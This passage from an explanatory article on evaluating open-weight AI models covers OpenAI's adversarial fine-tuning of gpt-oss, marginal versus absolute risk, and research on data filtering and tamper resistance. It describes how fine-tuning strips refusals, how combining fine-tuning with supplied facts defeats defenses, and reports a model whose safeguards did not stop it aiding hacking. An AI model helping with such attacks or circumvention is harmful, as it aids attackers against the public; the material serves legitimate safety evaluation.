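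where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and α measures how much the extra attempts help. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. From the curve that fitted their results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program could make that many. On a live network, hundreds of failed attacks would probably give the attacker away.

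Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) read a draft and some unpublished details and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. It turned down a request to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests because it expected little further gain. Its Safety Advisory Group then concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field, even after fine-tuning.

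### Does the study establish an upper bound?

The argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is below the threshold because o3 is below it and gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 on nearly every test. Few attackers could match this fine-tuning. On the hacking tests, several unrelated methods ended at about the same score, which makes a limit more believable.

Wallace and colleagues list three ways in which they may have fallen short of the model's best:

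- **Data.** Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking set, for instance, contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- **Scaffolding.** The model had only basic tools, although other researchers have got better results from systems that divide a task among several agents.
- **Knowledge.** They did no further pretraining, and many harmful abilities depend on knowing facts more than on reasoning.

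The third gap may be the most serious for biology. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted secrets, RL taught a model none of the facts it couldn't already guess. Training on the right documents might therefore help an attacker in ways that OpenAI's RL runs would not reveal. A browser can make up for this only when the facts are online.

How much these gaps matter depends on how far the scores were from the danger level. In hacking the distance was large. No model could complete a single range unaided, so OpenAI's elicitation could have fallen well short without changing the conclusion. In biology the distance was much smaller. OpenAI had already begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. The conclusion about gpt-oss holds only if a better team could not have raised gpt-oss from roughly o3's level to roughly ChatGPT Agent's. Outsiders can't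 judge this from the comparison with o3, because it gives no margin in points.

The tests also add uncertainty, because most were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task and some had error ranges several points wide. In its model card, OpenAI describes the results on the hacking challenges as probable lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. The study is good evidence that an attacker of the kind it describes could not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3 with the methods of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about anyone with better data or later methods.

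### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. The *absolute* risk of a release is the harm that people could do with the model, whatever else is available. The *marginal* risk counts only the harm that existing models would not already have made possible. If A(new) is the best score an attacker could get from the new model, and A(old) the best from any existing open model, the release adds

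max(A(new) − A(old), 0).

To put an upper bound on what a release adds, an evaluator needs a high estimate of A(new) and a low estimate of A(old). OpenAI's comparison has the right form because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do. Suppose fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 and the best rival scores 47 without fine-tuning. The apparent gain is 3 points, but if fine-tuning would lift the rival to 52, the release adds nothing. Leaving the rivals untuned therefore errs on the side of caution by overstating the gain. The comparison can still understate the gain if 50 is too low an estimate for gpt-oss.

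On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without advancing them significantly.

This conclusion depended on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had released the same weights a few weeks earlier, the marginal risk would have been higher, although the absolute risk would have been the same.

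Marginal risk is worth considering when one company's restraint would change very little, but it can't show that a model is safe, and small increases can add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test with a danger threshold of 60, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the seventh release crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so by comparing gpt-oss with its own threshold, which is a more important comparison than the one with other open models.

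### How far open models trail closed ones

The risk that a new release adds depends on how good open models already are, and they have stayed fairly close to the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. AISI measures hacking ability separately.

| Measured by | Period | Ability | How far open models trailed |
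|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The delay varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

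AISI's figures for 2026 come mainly from GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On longer attacks in simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The attack on one of these networks requires 32 consecutive steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the results on longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

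Closed models became much better at hacking in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would soon do the same. A later test suggests that open models had not yet caught up. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model. It did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but was far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

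AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in its July report, and thinks it probably underestimated such models slightly. Its results are therefore closer to prompted scores than to fine-tuned ones. The small gains from training gpt-oss on hacking support the view that the underestimate is slight. But gpt-oss failed mostly because it was a poor agent in general. A model that manages its time and tools well might gain more from training on hacking, so the gpt-oss result may not hold for its successors.

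The delay also limits how long a bound on a closed model is useful. A bound on what prompting can elicit may be enough for a closed model, but if an open model of similar ability appears half a year later, outsiders can fine-tune that one instead. The closed model's bound, though still true, then no longer describes what attackers can do. AISI sees the delay as time for defenders to prepare, for instance by using the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards.

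### How the bound ages

A released model's weights stay the same, but people get more out of them as everything around them improves. OpenAI's study touched on most of the ways this happens.

Better tools and scaffolds need no training. A later scaffold might catch many of the mistakes seen in the gpt-oss hacking tests, such as waiting on slow commands or giving up too early. A scaffold written for a newer model may also work with an older one.

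Cheaper computing lets an attacker make more attempts. According to AISI, a run of up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1 million could pay for about 12,000 runs with Opus or 840,000 with DeepSeek. The extra runs help only if some of them succeed and the attacker can tell which. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its score didn't improve.

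Training data and methods also improve. Newer models can write demonstrations that nobody could have supplied when the old model came out. A first attempt at training can also miss much of what a model can do. In the automated research project described earlier, AI agents with access to the true score got far more out of the same student model than two people had.

An evaluator can allow for all this with a margin that grows over time:

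m(t) = m₀ + r × t,

where m₀ is the margin on the day of release, t is the time since then in years, and r is the number of points that better methods add each year. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 45, the starting margin is 10 and the danger threshold is 60. If r is 6 points a year, the bound starts at 55 and reaches 60 after ten months. A developer that could withdraw the model might accept this and test again after six months. A developer about to publish the weights needs a bound that holds for as long as the model will be useful to an attacker.

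The hard part is estimating r. Scores from newer models don't help, because they reflect both better methods and better weights. The direct way is to fine-tune an old open model with current methods and measure how far it exceeds its original fine-tuned score. The gpt-oss model is a good candidate, since its weights are public and OpenAI has a record of its 2025 scores. One comparison would estimate r for that model and those tests, and several would show how much r varies.

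An outdated bound on an old open model may matter less once newer open models are available. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, while Kimi K2.6, released less than nine months later, scores about 152. An attacker in 2026 would usually do better to start from the newer model, so the bound on gpt-oss could fail without adding to the danger. But newer models don't replace older ones for every purpose; for example, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which makes it easy to run in private. An old model could also become more attractive to attackers if later ones had less knowledge of dangerous subjects or were harder to retrain.

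### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Since developers can't repair a model after release, they have to make it safer beforehand. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that fine-tuning has no latent knowledge to bring out.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, but for some of them the data excluded documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter used a list of biological terms and removed 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder version used a small classifier to put back some of the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

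The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subject but matched the unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were far more resistant to this than models with safeguards added after pretraining, where the safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

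The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large number. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get. The questions and documents they used as a harmless stand-in cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That cost is a serious obstacle, but probably not a decisive one, for an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget like the one in OpenAI's study.

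After filtering, fine-tuning has to teach the model rather than elicit what it already knows, which takes far more data. The score an attacker can reach then depends heavily on how much good data they can obtain, which evaluators may find easier to estimate than the chance that someone finds a clever new prompt.

An attacker can get around the filter by putting the missing information in the prompt, because a model can use a fact it was never taught. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a short scientific summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summaries. Adding circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on certain subjects, prevented this. But none of the defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the summaries. An attacker who trains a model and gives it a web browser,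 as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, combines the same two methods.

OpenAI had also limited the biology in gpt-oss's training data by filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of these cuts, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the cuts had no visible effect.

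The two results are compatible. If a fact appears in 40 documents, halving the data leaves about 20, which may be plenty for learning it, while a filter that removes 98% of them leaves about one. O'Brien and colleagues also ran the better-controlled experiment, because they changed only the data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate models that may differ in many other ways. But the filtered models were small, had no training in following instructions, and were tested only on knowledge. It remains to be tested whether thorough filtering would work as well in a model the size of gpt-oss, which can reason at length and look things up.

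O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking may also be hard to filter, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which developers will want to keep.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and try to make the model's safeguards hard to remove. Che and colleagues found that one such method, TAR, was more resistant than others but damaged the model's fluency. A broader test in 2026 had similar results for many more methods.

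In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the highest score, as long as the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but could do very little. One such model's score on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

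Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, including five with special defenses. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18%. The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters, and none reliably withstood the attacks while leaving the model useful. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to change.

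These scores measure whether a model will help, and a willing model may still lack the skill to do harm. The results therefore apply only to the first part of OpenAI's procedure, the removal of refusals. They imply that anyone estimating what an open-weight model could do should assume its refusals are gone and test a version without them.

The strength of the attack also matters. Hossain and colleagues note that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while independent testers have found that even the best defenses fail after several hundred. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the team that built the filter, so it should be tested independently too. In one trial, Hossain and colleagues adjusted a defense called Booster to resist a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. The adjustment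 lowered one model's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but every version they tried scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack.
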